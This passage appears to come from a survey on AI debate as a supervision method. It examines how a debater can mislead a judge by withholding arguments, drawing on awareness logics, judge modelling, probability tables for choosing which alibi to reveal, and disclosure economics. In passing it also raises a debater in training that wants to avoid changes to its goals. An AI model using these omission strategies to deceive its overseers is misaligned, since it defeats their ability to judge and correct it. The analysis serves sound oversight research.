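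The logic works much better for the debaters. Suppose Alice knows of a flaw in her own answer and is deciding whether to withhold it. Since she holds the argument that exposes the flaw, she can consider worlds where Bob holds it too and worlds where he doesn't, just as the suspect does with e and f. She can therefore weigh the risk that Bob will expose the omission. She can't worry about a flaw she has missed, because the logic has her believe that Bob has missed it too. This second limitation is tolerable in a theory of withholding, since a debater can only withhold an argument she already holds.

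We can therefore use this logic to describe how a debater sees a trusting judge, but it is a poor description of a judge who knows why she was asked to judge.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

The detective might fail to take account of Venice for two different reasons. She may have thought of the trip and be unsure whether it took place, or it may never have occurred to her. Ordinary epistemic logic handles uncertainty well. She would consider two worlds possible, one where the twin was in Venice and another where he was in Amsterdam.

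In Schwarzentruber and colleagues' first logic, the worlds differ only in who holds which arguments. If f is in the detective's awareness set, it defeats c because nothing attacks it, even if she has only heard a rumour. Otherwise f has no effect, and the logic allows nothing in between. In the four-world model, the suspect is sure that the butcher fired him, and his uncertainty about e is only about whether the detective has heard it.

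A modeller can imitate doubt about f by adding a rival argument, for example that the twin's neighbours saw him at home that evening. This argument and f attack each other, so the grounded labelling leaves both undecided, and c, b and a become undecided in turn. The detective then suspends judgment, as she should. But this requires her to have a counterargument, whereas a real detective may doubt a rumour without one.

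Wang and Fujieda (2022), in *Static Knowledge vs. Dynamic Argumentation*, object to this family of models because knowledge and arguments are in separate layers and can vary independently. In their alternative, an argument is a set of possible worlds, and making it means claiming that the actual world is in the set. An honest and rational participant can use an argument exactly when the set includes every world they can't rule out. So a detective who is unsure about the trip can't honestly argue that the twin was in Venice, which seems right. However, every non-empty set of worlds counts as an argument, and anyone who knows enough has it available, so the model can't represent someone who knows enough to make an argument but hasn't thought of it. Wang and Fujieda also suggest that we learn what others know from what they argue. That works for what an honest debater has said, but a debater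 who is withholding something has more arguments available than he uses. Lorini (2025), in *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments*, also ties arguments more closely to belief, by building them from each agent's belief base.

The difference matters in practice because an uncertain judge can ask questions. A detective who is wondering about the twin's whereabouts can ask the suspect, who then has to answer, lie or visibly refuse, but she can't ask if the idea has never occurred to her.

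It also limits what we can conclude from Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Their judge knew the position of each hidden pixel but not its value, so this is a case of uncertainty. Someone judging a debate about medical treatment has no comparable way to locate the missing arguments. A judge could be quite good at allowing for hidden pixels and still be unable to allow for an argument she has never imagined.

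### Believing that something is missing

People often know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. A patient may be sure that her surgeon knows of complications she has never heard of. Logicians have several ways to represent this.

Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning about knowledge of unawareness*, start from the observation that the standard logics of awareness can express this only by naming a specific fact. To say that someone knows there are facts she is unaware of, one has to pick a fact and say that she knows she is unaware of that one. They add quantifiers, which makes it possible to say that she knows there exists some fact of which she is unaware. Carried over to arguments, the judge's belief becomes

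B₂ ∃x (owns₁(x) ∧ ¬owns₂(x)).

Because the quantifier comes after B₂, the detective believes that he holds some argument she lacks, but she has no particular argument in mind. Ågotnes and Alechina give almost the same example in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, in which Ann knows that Bill is aware of something she is not aware of. They note that Halpern and Rêgo's logic can express this but is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid. Ågotnes and Alechina's own logic is decidable and can express some of these statements.

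A judge also needs to be able to change her mind about whether anything is missing. She may start a debate certain that the debaters have more to say, and after a long exchange think they have probably covered everything. Halpern and Rêgo's original logic cannot represent an agent who is unsure whether she is aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixes this by letting different worlds have different languages. The judge can then consider one world whose language contains only what she has already thought of, and another whose language contains more.

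These logics deal with facts or formulas in general, so they don't represent what a missing argument would attack. Nearly every judge should believe that the debaters know something she doesn't, but most of it will be irrelevant. To reach a verdict, she needs to know whether the missing argument would defeat the one she is relying on.

Schwarzentruber and colleagues address this problem in the second half of their paper. They describe a non-expert who knows of no objection to her idea but thinks an expert might have one. In their first logic, she has to believe that her idea faces no objection. In their second logic, each world has its own attack graph, which may include placeholders written ?₀, ?₁ and so on. A placeholder stands for an argument that she can imagine existing but can't use in a debate. The containment condition still applies to real arguments but not to placeholders.

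After the detective hears c, she considers two worlds possible. In one, the graph contains only her own arguments a, b, c and e, so c is in, b is out and a is in. In the other, the suspect also holds ?₀, which attacks c. Nothing attacks ?₀, so it is in, c is out, b is in and a is out. She still doesn't know about Venice, but she is no longer certain that her verdict matches the pooled one, and she can suspect a misleading omission.

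The second logic also has labels for what an argument is about. Schwarzentruber and colleagues give the example of someone who has no objection to an argument herself but believes that another participant has one about global warming. The detective might think the suspect has an objection to c about his twin's movements. That would be enough for her to ask where the twin was that night, and the answer may let her replace the placeholder with f.

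However, the detective can imagine an unknown attacker for any argument, including an innocent man's true alibi and the witnesses' report. If she rejected every argument that might have an unknown attacker, she would accept nothing. The model contains both worlds but no information about which is more likely, so her suspicion needs further support, such as evidence from how the suspect chose what to tell her.

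A full accusation of withholding also takes more than a placeholder. The detective has to believe that the suspect holds an attacker of c and that he thinks she lacks *that same* attacker. In the second logic she can believe that he has some attacker of c, and she can believe that he thinks she lacks some attacker of c, but nothing links the two. Schwarzentruber and colleagues sketch a third logic that can follow one argument through several people's beliefs. In it we can write the accusation as

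B₂⟨U⟩(⟨attacks⟩isarg(c) ∧ ownedby(1) ∧ B₁¬ownedby(2)),

where ⟨U⟩ means "there is an argument such that". Read aloud, the detective believes that there is an argument that attacks c, that the suspect has it, and that he believes she does not.

Checking whether a statement is consistent is PSPACE-complete in the first logic and takes up to exponential time in the second, and Schwarzentruber and colleagues conjecture that it is harder still in the third. The third logic is also the least developed. They call it preliminary, and their definition of its models drops both awareness conditions. Yet it is the one needed to model a judge who can accuse a debater of withholding an argument the judge has never heard.

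## How a debater chooses what to reveal

The murder suspect must choose among four arguments that the detective may not have heard, which are c (the twin), d (the butcher's job), e (the firing) and f (Venice). His best choice depends on whether she already holds e or f, and he has only his model of the judge to go by. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel criticize earlier game-theoretic work for assuming that a speaker knows either everything the other side holds or none of it. The suspect falls between these two cases.

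We assume for now that the detective makes a credulous update, meaning she adds whatever he says to her awareness set and infers nothing from what he leaves out.

### Persuasion from the speaker's perspective

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel call a set of arguments B persuasive if revealing it actually gives the hearer the verdict that the speaker wants. They call B persuasive *from the speaker's perspective* if it would give her that verdict in every world he considers possible. Write D₂(v) for the set of arguments the detective holds in world v, and V, as before, for the verdict on a. In the actual world w, the suspect regards B as persuasive when

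V(D₂(v) ∪ B) = in, for every world v that his arrows from w reach.

Their definition also allows weaker goals, such as having argument *a* labelled *in* by some complete labellings but not others. The strongest goal, having *a* labelled *in* by every complete labelling, is equivalent to having it labelled *in* by the grounded labelling.

In the four-world model, the detective holds a and b in every world. She holds nothing else in w1, but she also holds e in w2 (the actual world), f in w3, and both e and f in w4. If the suspect considers all four worlds possible, no selection passes the test, because in w4 the detective can already defeat both alibis.

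Now suppose the actual world is w2, but he is wrongly convinced that the butcher hasn't talked to the police, so he considers only w1 and w3. The job alibi d gets him a verdict of innocence in both. The twin alibi c fails in w3, where she knows about Venice, so he tells her about the job. But in w2 she has been to the butcher's, so e defeats d, b stays in, and she rejects his innocence. She would have accepted his innocence if he had told her about the twin.

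In Proietti and Yuste-Ginel's version, the suspect considers only a world like w1. Both c and d then pass the test, and the definition gives him no reason to prefer one over the other.

They also warn that some mistakes are irreparable, and give choosing d as an example. With the attacks used here, however, the suspect can recover from it. If he then reveals c, e keeps d out, nothing else attacks c, and a is in. He does worse if he mentions the job (d) and also volunteers that his twin was in Venice (f). The set {d, f} passes the test in w1 and w3 just as {d} does, since f doesn't damage d. In w2, though, the detective is then aware of both e and f, and no later argument can save the suspect. He can't take f back, because awareness sets only grow in this logic. The sets {d} and {d, f} rank equally under the definition, but a careful debater would choose {d} and keep c in reserve.

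### When the debater's confidence is justified

A selection that passes the test is sure to succeed if the actual world is among those the suspect considers possible, because he has checked the selection in all of them. The actual world is always among them if he has knowledge rather than belief.

He can also succeed with some false beliefs about what the detective knows. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show in their Proposition 4 that if none of the arguments he doesn't realize she holds attacks any of the other arguments she will hold after he speaks, a selection that passes his test will persuade her. Suppose he considers only w1 possible, but the actual world is w2. He has missed the argument e, which attacks d but not a, b or c. He can therefore safely reveal c, but not d.

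This condition covers arguments he doesn't realize she has, but he may also credit her with an argument she lacks. Suppose he assumes that the police already know about his twin, a well-known criminal. He thinks she holds a, b and c, when she holds only a and b. He concludes that she already accepts his innocence, so he says nothing. He meets the condition, because he is aware that she holds both a and b, yet she rejects his innocence. The proposition must also require that, in every world he considers, she holds only arguments she actually has.

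This gap matters for AI debate, because the more a debater knows, the more arguments it can wrongly suppose the judge to have.

### Choosing by probability

A test that a selection passes only if it succeeds in every possible world is often too strict to be useful. When the suspect can't rule out any of the four worlds, the test doesn't help him choose, even though some selections are clearly better than others. He can choose better by estimating how likely each world is.

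The table shows her verdict on *a* for three selections, along with two estimates he might make. On day one of the investigation she has probably found out little. By day seven she has probably found one of the two counterarguments.

| The detective already holds | He reveals c | He reveals d | He reveals c and d | Probability, day one | Probability, day seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | in | in | undecided | 0.5 | 0.1 |
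| a, b, e | in | out | in | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, b, f | out | in | in | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| a, b, e, f | out | out | out | 0.1 | 0.1 |

His chance of a verdict of innocence is the sum of the probabilities of the rows marked "in".

| | c | d | c and d | All four arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Day seven | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each of the three selections fails in exactly one of the three situations where he could win, so he should pick the one that fails in the least likely situation. On day one, he should mention only his twin. On day seven, he should offer both alibis, even though they contradict each other, because she has probably found the argument that eliminates one of them, which leaves the other uncontradicted.

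The best selection also depends on what he needs. If suspended judgment is enough to keep him out of prison, "undecided" counts as a success, and revealing both alibis gives him a 0.9 chance on either day. The twin alibi alone still gives only 0.8 or 0.5. His choice is difficult because the alibis conflict. If c and d didn't attack each other, offering both would get a verdict of innocence in three of the four situations, and neither alibi alone could do better.

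He does better still if he can watch her reaction. Suppose he reveals c, stops if she accepts his innocence, and adds d if she doesn't. He then succeeds unless she holds both e and f, which gives him a 0.9 chance of outright acceptance on either day. A debater who can see the judge's provisional verdict can therefore manage with a less accurate model of the judge. This assumes that she remains credulous when he changes his story, though most detectives would grow more suspicious.

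A suspect always loses by revealing everything if the pooled verdict is against him, so any selection of arguments that wins is a misleading omission. If the pooled graph instead supports his innocence, he can reveal everything he holds, and a credulous judge will end up with that graph and accept his innocence, whatever she knew beforehand. He doesn't need a model of the judge to do this. As long as time is unlimited and nobody else is selecting arguments, guessing what the judge knows is useful mainly to a debater who can't win by telling her everything.

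A word limit removes much of this advantage. A debater with the better case who has room for only two arguments also has to guess which two the judge doesn't already know. So if an AI system models its judge, that is weak evidence that it intends to mislead her.

### Where the judge model comes from

Researchers who study strategic argument usually call one participant's picture of another an "opponent model". When the other participant also gives the verdict, this includes the judge model. The models in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) are recursive. The suspect's model contains what he thinks the detective knows, what he thinks she thinks he knows, and so on. The deeper levels matter only when she acts on her own beliefs rather than merely absorbing what he says. For example, if the suspect thinks she doesn't know he has a twin,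 he won't expect her to ask about one.

Rienstra and colleagues describe three ways of using a model of the opponent. In the simplest, the agent treats the model as correct and looks for the best move against it. In the second, the agent assigns probabilities to several possible models, as in the table. The third adds virtual arguments, which the agent doesn't know but allows for in the opponent's reasoning.

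A virtual argument can change the suspect's choice. On day one, c gives him a 0.8 chance and d gives him 0.6. Suppose he fears that she also has an objection to the twin story that he has never thought of, a fear the awareness logic cannot represent. If he gives this a probability of 0.3, independent of what she knows about e and f, his chance with c falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and he should switch to d. He should switch whenever the probability exceeds 0.25.

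Rienstra and colleagues implemented the three approaches and report that the more expressive models improved an agent's performance in dialogues. This supports using richer models when software plays both sides, but it doesn't show that an agent can obtain an accurate model of a person.

Past conversations are one source of the probabilities. In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis et al. (2013) start with the arguments an agent already attributes to its opponent and add others that seem related, based on the agent's experience. If detectives who asked about a suspect's job have usually also known why he left it, a question about the job should make the suspect more confident that this detective holds e. Computing these likelihoods exactly takes time exponential in the amount of related information, so they estimate them by random sampling.

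An agent can also learn during the conversation. In Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, an agent that explains its decisions keeps a probability for each possible state of a person's knowledge. It starts with all states equally likely. After each argument A it adjusts them using a number q, which reflects how far the person trusts the agent's argument or how certain she is of her own:

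- The states that fit A now share a total probability of q.
- The states that do not fit A share 1 − q.
- Within each group, the states keep their relative probabilities.

The suspect can use the same rule to update his judge model. Suppose that on day one the detective casually asks him whether anyone in his family has been to Italy, and he becomes 90% sure that she holds f. The two situations in which she holds f rise in probability from 0.1 each to 0.45 each. The other two fall from 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.06 and 0.04. He learns from her question to avoid alibi c, because his chance with it drops from 0.8 to 0.1. His best choice is now d, at about 0.51.

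Tang and colleagues built their method to improve explanations, and they report greater trust and satisfaction among the people in their study. But the feedback they collect would be equally useful to a debater who wants to mislead. When a judge says how convincing she finds each argument, an honest debater can learn what to clarify, but a dishonest one can also learn what to avoid.

### Planning a sequence of arguments

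When the other party can reply, the debater has to plan a whole course of conversation. Tanja Daub treats this as an automated planning problem in a thesis abstract included in *The Second Summer School on Argumentation* (Gaggl and Thimm, 2016). A planner receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In a persuasion dialogue, the actions are utterances, and the goal is any state in which the opponent accepts the topic.

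Daub distinguishes simple plans from policies. A simple plan fixes the order of arguments in advance, whatever the opponent says. The suspect's "twin first, then the job" is a simple plan if the conversation stops when the detective accepts his innocence. A policy can give a different reply to each objection. Daub proposes to find the simple plan most likely to succeed, identify the opponents it fails against, plan again for those, and merge the resulting plans into a policy.

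The dialogues in this work were small. According to Daub, the earlier methods, including that of Rienstra and colleagues, handled up to 10 arguments, and a planning project at King's College London had reached 15 by giving up on optimal strategies. These limits show how quickly exact planning becomes computationally demanding once an agent is unsure what the other side knows. We can infer little from them about what a modern AI debater can do, because language models don't search for arguments in this way.

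### Trials with people

Real people's judgments often don't follow mechanically from the arguments they hold, as the detective's verdict does. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) use an attack graph to record which arguments oppose which, but they don't use labellings to predict what people will accept. They cite studies in which labellings predicted people's judgments rather poorly. Their system instead estimates how strongly a person believes each argument and which of the person's concerns it relates to.

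In one of their examples, a health adviser wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking. The student is reluctant and doesn't say why. She may think that quitting will make her too anxious to eat, or that it will make her eat more and put on weight. The adviser has to guess which, because answering the wrong worry won't help. The adviser's uncertainty resembles the suspect's uncertainty about e and f.

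A debater can also choose arguments to match the listener's concerns. Suppose a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by near a university and has time for one argument. The money will pay for cancer research and hearing equipment. The fundraiser guesses that the passer-by is a professor and mentions the research. Neither argument defeats the other, so an attack graph provides no basis for preferring one, and a credulous judge would reach the same verdict after hearing either argument or both. Much of the tailoring that makes persuasion effective may therefore involve no misleading omission.

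Hadoux and colleagues used data from crowdworkers to build the argument graphs and to predict users' beliefs and concerns. During a conversation, their system chooses its next argument by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have done well in the simulations. They tested the system on human participants against a baseline whose strategy ignored beliefs and concerns, and they report that the tailored system performed better.

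The trial is evidence that a model of the listener helps a system persuade real people. The tailored system used both beliefs and concerns, so comparing it with the baseline doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also didn't test whether participants ended up with better-supported views, which is what matters for debate as a method of supervision.

### Simulations of deception and silence

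Kokusho and Takahashi, in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, simulated the kind of dialogue Takahashi and Yokohama had defined, in which a participant may accuse the other of hiding an argument. They used five tree-shaped attack graphs, each with fewer than 20 arguments. One participant held the whole graph and the other about half, and only one had a model of the other's arguments. Varying who held the whole graph and who had the model gave four set-ups. They ran 50 cases for each set-up and played out every possible dialogue in each case. They counted the persuader as dominant in a case if she won at least as many dialogues as she lost.

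The table gives the percentage of cases in which the persuader was dominant. A move counts as dishonest if the speaker asserts an argument that is not "in" on their own graph.

| Holds the whole graph | Has a model of the other | Both may be dishonest | Persuader must be honest | Both may be dishonest, silence only as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 36 | 32 | 36 |
| Persuadee | Persuadee | 40 | 40 | 40 |
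| Persuader | Persuadee | 62 | 60 | 50 |
| Persuadee | Persuader | 40 | 40 | 64 |

Allowing the persuader to be dishonest changed the result in at most two of the 50 cases, and requiring the persuadee to be honest changed none. Kokusho and Takahashi write in their abstract that dishonest arguments affect the chances of success, but in their discussion they report no significant effect from dishonesty or from passing a turn. The small differences fit the discussion better. Forbidding participants to pass while they still had something to say made a larger difference in two of the set-ups, and the persuader did worse in one and better in the other.

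They also scored the dialogues as debates, judging only the arguments the participants had disclosed. By this measure, the persuadee's freedom to stay silent mostly helped the persuader. In the table's first set-up, the persuader was dominant in 68% of cases when the persuadee could pass at any time, compared with 34% when he could pass only if he had no other move left. This was because, under the rules for this comparison, the persuader also passed whenever he did, so the debate ended with her last claim standing.

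These figures probably understate what a skilled deceiver could achieve, because the simulation gives every possible dialogue equal weight, including those in which the persuader chooses badly. When the detective holds only a and b, six of the suspect's sixteen selections win, so a suspect who picks at random succeeds 37.5% of the time, while one who knows what the detective holds always succeeds. The experiment also can't isolate the value of a judge model. When the persuader had the whole graph, she was dominant less often with a model of the persuadee (36%) than without one (62%). Kokusho and Takahashi had expected the opposite, and attributed the result to differences in the persuadee's starting arguments.

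Debaters can also argue selectively without wanting to win. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), two simulated debaters both want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's payoff is w·v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of changes of mind, and w is the weight on truth. They choose arguments based on whether they or their partner accept the premises and the conclusion. Some strategies produce only valid arguments that never require anybody to revise a belief, and pairs who use them learn little. In this model, a stronger preference for truth can even lead to equilibria with less accurate beliefs. The model has no judge and no private arguments, so it isn't a model of withholding, but it suggests that removing the incentive to win wouldn't by itself make debate informative.

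### How hard it is to find a winning selection

The suspect can check sixteen selections by hand. With 20 private arguments there are about a million selections, and with 40 about a trillion. In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013) ask whether a debater can avoid searching through them.

In one debate game, both players know the same facts, but each also has private rules for drawing conclusions from them. When a player makes an argument, the rules used in it become public, and the opponent can then use them too. On each turn, a player must find a subset of his private rules that, together with the public ones, proves his claim.

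Revealing a rule can help the other side by supplying a missing piece of its argument. In one example, a man accused of murder explains that the police found his identity card near the body because somebody had stolen it. Later he says that he was at a certain facility at the time of the murder. Nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the prosecutor can now use his alibi to attack his claim that the card was stolen.

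Two further examples show why rules of thumb fail. The proponent wants to prove g, and the facts are x, y and z. The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies", and ¬ means "not".

| Proponent's private rules | Opponent's private rules | What the proponent should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| x ⇒ g; y ⇒ m; m ⇒ g | m ⇒ n; n and z ⇒ ¬g | Only x ⇒ g |
| x ⇒ g; y ⇒ ¬m | y and m ⇒ ¬g; z ⇒ m | Both rules |

In the top row, a proponent who reveals everything also establishes m, which the opponent can use to argue against g. In the bottom row, a proponent who reveals only x ⇒ g leaves m unchallenged, and the opponent again uses m against g. So a player who only wants to win can't rely on either revealing everything or revealing as little as possible.

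If we pool all the rules in the top row, the arguments for and against g cancel out and neither conclusion stands. The short answer wins only because it hides this, so it is a misleading omission. In the bottom row, the pooled rules support g and full disclosure wins, as it did for the suspect whose innocence the pooled graph supported.

Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether a winning subset exists is NP-complete. A player can check a proposed subset quickly, in time proportional to the size of the theory, but a method for quickly finding one in every case would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof takes a problem already known to be NP-complete, in which an agent must decide which of its intentions to give up so that it can meet its obligations, and translates it into the argument game.

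The problem is computationally hard because a player must select which rules to reveal. When all the rules are public, each player can calculate in linear time whether the rules prove the claim, and the game ends in one move. A player who has decided to reveal everything also has only one calculation to make.

The computational difficulty of choosing what to reveal does not guarantee the judge's protection. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary debates may contain few arguments or have a structure that makes the choice easy. A dishonest debater can also do plenty of damage with a rule of thumb that finds a winning selection most of the time when one exists.

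In another respect, the problem is harder than the theorem suggests, because the theorem covers only a single turn. It establishes how hard it is to decide whether some selection proves the claim against the rules that are public now, without accounting for what the opponent may reveal next. A player who also wants to survive the reply has to consider rules he has never seen. Governatori and colleagues suggest treating this as a game in which each player has a probability distribution over the other's possible private theories, and they expect that solving it would take a great deal of computation.

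## How the judge updates and what silence tells her

So far the detective has added whatever the suspect says to her awareness set and inferred nothing from what he leaves out. The logic of announcements formalizes this credulous update and shows in a few lines why silence has no effect on her. A more suspicious detective might check what she hears, or ask why he stopped talking. Of these two responses, logicians have mostly studied the first and economists the second.

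### The credulous update in formulas

When a speaker announces an argument x, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel leave the worlds and arrows in place and change only the awareness sets. What participant i holds in world w, written Dᵢ(w), becomes

Dᵢ(w) ∪ {x}.

The formula [x!]φ means that φ is true after this change. A second operator, [+x], adds the condition that the speaker must hold x, and otherwise nothing changes. The term "open update" refers to the hearer's credulous response.

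Reduction axioms translate a statement about the situation after an announcement into one about the situation before it. This lets us find out what is true after the announcement without redrawing the model.

| After the announcement | Equivalent statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [x!]ownsᵢ(x) | always true | Everyone now holds x |
| [x!]ownsᵢ(y), for any other argument y | ownsᵢ(y) | Only x has spread |
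| [x!]¬φ | ¬[x!]φ | The announcement has exactly one outcome |
| [x!](φ ∧ ψ) | [x!]φ ∧ [x!]ψ | Each half can be checked separately |
| [x!]Bᵢφ | Bᵢ[x!]φ | The arrows have not moved |
| [+x]φ | [x!]φ if the speaker holds x, otherwise φ | He can't announce what he lacks |

Each step moves the announcement further into the formula until it reaches a statement about who owns what, where it disappears. So a complete set of axioms for the logic without announcements gives a complete set for the logic with them.

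Suppose the suspect announces c, the twin alibi, and withholds f, the trip to Venice. Does the detective then believe that he lacks f?

1. We start with [c!]B₂¬owns₁(f).
2. The arrows have not moved, so this is equivalent to B₂[c!]¬owns₁(f).
3. Moving the announcement past the negation gives B₂¬[c!]owns₁(f).
4. Since f is a different argument from c, this is just B₂¬owns₁(f).

The last line is the belief she had before he spoke. The same calculation works for every argument except c, so she learns nothing about his other arguments from his choosing c and stopping.

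In a 2021 follow-up, the two logicians explain why they add arguments to awareness sets instead of using the textbook kind of announcement, which deletes worlds. If the detective has never heard of the twin alibi, she considers only worlds in which the suspect lacks it. Announcing "the suspect holds c" would delete all of them, and someone with no possible worlds left believes everything, including contradictions.

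### A judge who checks what she hears

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel end their first paper by noting that a hearer might suspect the speaker of dishonesty and revise her views more prudently. Their follow-up allows for this by using event models, which list the events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for it to occur, and an effect on awareness sets. Each participant has arrows between events, just as between worlds, so a participant can be wrong about what has just happened.

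We update by pairing each world with every event whose precondition holds there. A participant has an arrow from one pair to another if she has an arrow between the two worlds and an arrow between the two events. A public announcement is a model with a single event. If the detective learns f privately, the model has two events, "she learns f" and "nothing happens". Her arrows lead from each event to itself, while the suspect's arrows all lead to "nothing happens".

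A distrustful hearer performs what the two logicians call a sceptic update. She adds the announced argument to her awareness set and privately learns an argument that attacks it, if there is one. In their example, a boy called Charlie wants chocolate and cites a scientific paper that says you can never eat too much of it. His mother looks up the paper and finds it has been retracted. Charlie thinks he has won, and she knows he thinks so.

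The detective can do the same. Suppose she holds only a and b, and the suspect correctly believes this. He tells her about his twin, and she then calls an airline and learns f. Now f puts c out, so b is in and she rejects the claim of innocence. The suspect noticed only his own announcement, so he believes she accepts the claim.

She has found the flaw in his alibi, but in this logic she doesn't conclude that he hid it. Before the call, the containment condition made her certain that he lacked f. Learning f privately changes only her own awareness set, so she is still certain that he has never heard of the trip and thinks he is honestly mistaken. To conclude that he hid the flaw, she would also have to learn something about him, such as that he drove his brother to the airport.

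Her verdict also depends on which attacker of c she finds, f or d.

| She already holds | Verdict on a if she finds f | Verdict on a if she finds d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | out | undecided |
| a, b, e | out | in |

In the bottom right cell, she hears about the twin, checks, and finds the butcher's job. But she already knows that the butcher fired him, so the job alibi fails and the twin alibi stands. She accepts his innocence after an honest effort to test it.

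A sceptic update also does not protect the judge when nothing attacks the statement itself. For example, a detective who has heard both alibis finds nothing against the suspect's admission that the butcher fired him, so the admission still wins the suspect the verdict while he withholds f. Checking statements catches a misleading omission only if the check happens to lead to the missing argument.

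### Trust that depends on the speaker's aims

People rarely distrust everything a speaker tells them. The follow-up paper takes an example of conditional trust from Akira Kurosawa's film *Kagemusha*. A clan wants its rivals to believe that its dead warlord is alive, so it holds a disguised funeral and sends a jar of his ashes onto a lake by raft. Enemy spies see this and begin to suspect the truth. But the warlord's double sees the spies, and the clan spreads the story that the jar was an offering of sake to the god of the lake, which the spies believe.

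They would have checked the story if they had known that the clan had seen them. As it is, they assume the clan thinks its secret is safe, so it has no apparent reason to invent an explanation. The two logicians turn this into a rule. The hearer checks an argument x if she believes that the speaker believes two things: that he hasn't yet achieved his goal, and that x will achieve it. In symbols, she checks x if

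B₂(B₁¬goal ∧ B₁[x!]goal).

Otherwise she accepts x without checking.

The clan can exploit the rule because it knows more about the spies' beliefs than they realize. A murder suspect can't do this as easily. The detective knows he is aware that she doubts him, so she would check any alibi that she thinks he expects to clear him. Similarly, a judge in an AI debate knows that the debaters are trying to win her verdict, so she has reason to check every statement that seems decisive.

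The rule still responds only to what the speaker says. To learn from his silence, the judge has to compare what he said with what he could have said.

### Unravelling

Economists studied this comparison in markets, where a seller or firm knows more than its customers or investors. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that silence should expose a withholder. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes it as a chain of disclosures. The firm with the most favourable information discloses it, so its audience infers that a silent firm has less favourable information. The firm with the second most favourable information then has a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

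Suppose the strength of a debater's case lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and his evidence shows exactly how strong it is. He wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. If she reads silence as the average, 0.5, every debater with a stronger case reveals his evidence. The silent ones then have cases between 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If she corrects her reading to 0.25, debaters between 0.25 and 0.5 also reveal their evidence, and the average among those still silent falls to 0.125. Each correction halves the figure, so the only reading of silence that needs no further correction is 0.

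The argument depends on several premises, and debate meets some of them better than others.

The evidence must be verifiable, meaning that a debater can hide it but not fake it. Otherwise a debater with a case of 0.1 would present evidence of 0.9, and the judge could learn nothing from it. The pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit game were verifiable. Many arguments in an ordinary debate are only partly verifiable, because the judge can check some of their premises but has to take others on trust.

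The judge must also know what the debater wants. Suppose half of all debaters want a high estimate, half want a low one, and she can't tell them apart. If she reads silence as 0.5, the first group hides everything below 0.5 and the second hides everything above it. The hidden cases then average 0.5, so her reading is correct and half the evidence stays hidden. Debate seems to avoid this problem because each debater openly argues for one answer.

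But a debater in training may have aims besides winning. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can change an AI system's utility function in response to what it does, which most economic models of a sender don't allow for. A debater that knows it is in training may want to avoid such changes, and the judge may then misread its silence. The agenda lists the effect of strategic disclosure on debate protocols as an open problem.

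The judge can assume the worst from silence only if disclosure doesn't reduce a debater's payoff. If revealing evidence reduces his payoff by 0.1, he stays silent whenever his case is weaker than 0.2. Silent debaters then average 0.1, so a debater at 0.2 receives 0.1 whether he speaks or not. In a debate with a word limit, a debater may leave out a moderately useful point to make room for a better one, so the judge should read its absence less harshly.

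The speaker may also be unsure what his audience wants to hear, which is the exception that the CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. Finally, the judge must know that the debater has any evidence. Often she doesn't, and this case has a simple mathematical form.

### When the debater may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. He explained that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) describe this as giving silence the benefit of the doubt, and *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) refers to the "ambiguity of silence".

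Keep the debater whose case is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1, but suppose he has evidence only with probability q. He will hide any evidence below some cut-off t. The judge then hears nothing from two groups:

- Debaters without evidence make up a share 1 − q of the total, and their cases average 0.5.
- Debaters who are hiding evidence make up a share qt, and their cases average t/2.

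Her best estimate after silence is the weighted average

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A debater exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Solving the equation gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

A credulous judge skips this calculation and keeps her starting average of 0.5 when a debater is silent, so debaters hide everything below 0.5. The table compares the two judges.

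| Probability that the debater has evidence (q) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic judge: cut-off, and her estimate after silence | 0.414 | 0.240 | 0.091 |
| Strategic judge: share of silent debaters who are hiding evidence | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| Credulous judge: cut-off, and her estimate after silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credulous judge: true average strength of the silent debaters' cases | 0.417 | 0.295 | 0.255 |

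When q is 0.5, a judge who ignores silence makes only a small error, because most silent debaters have nothing to show. When q is 0.99, her estimate is nearly twice what it should be. AI debaters will often know a great deal about the question, so a judge who ignores their silence makes the larger error.

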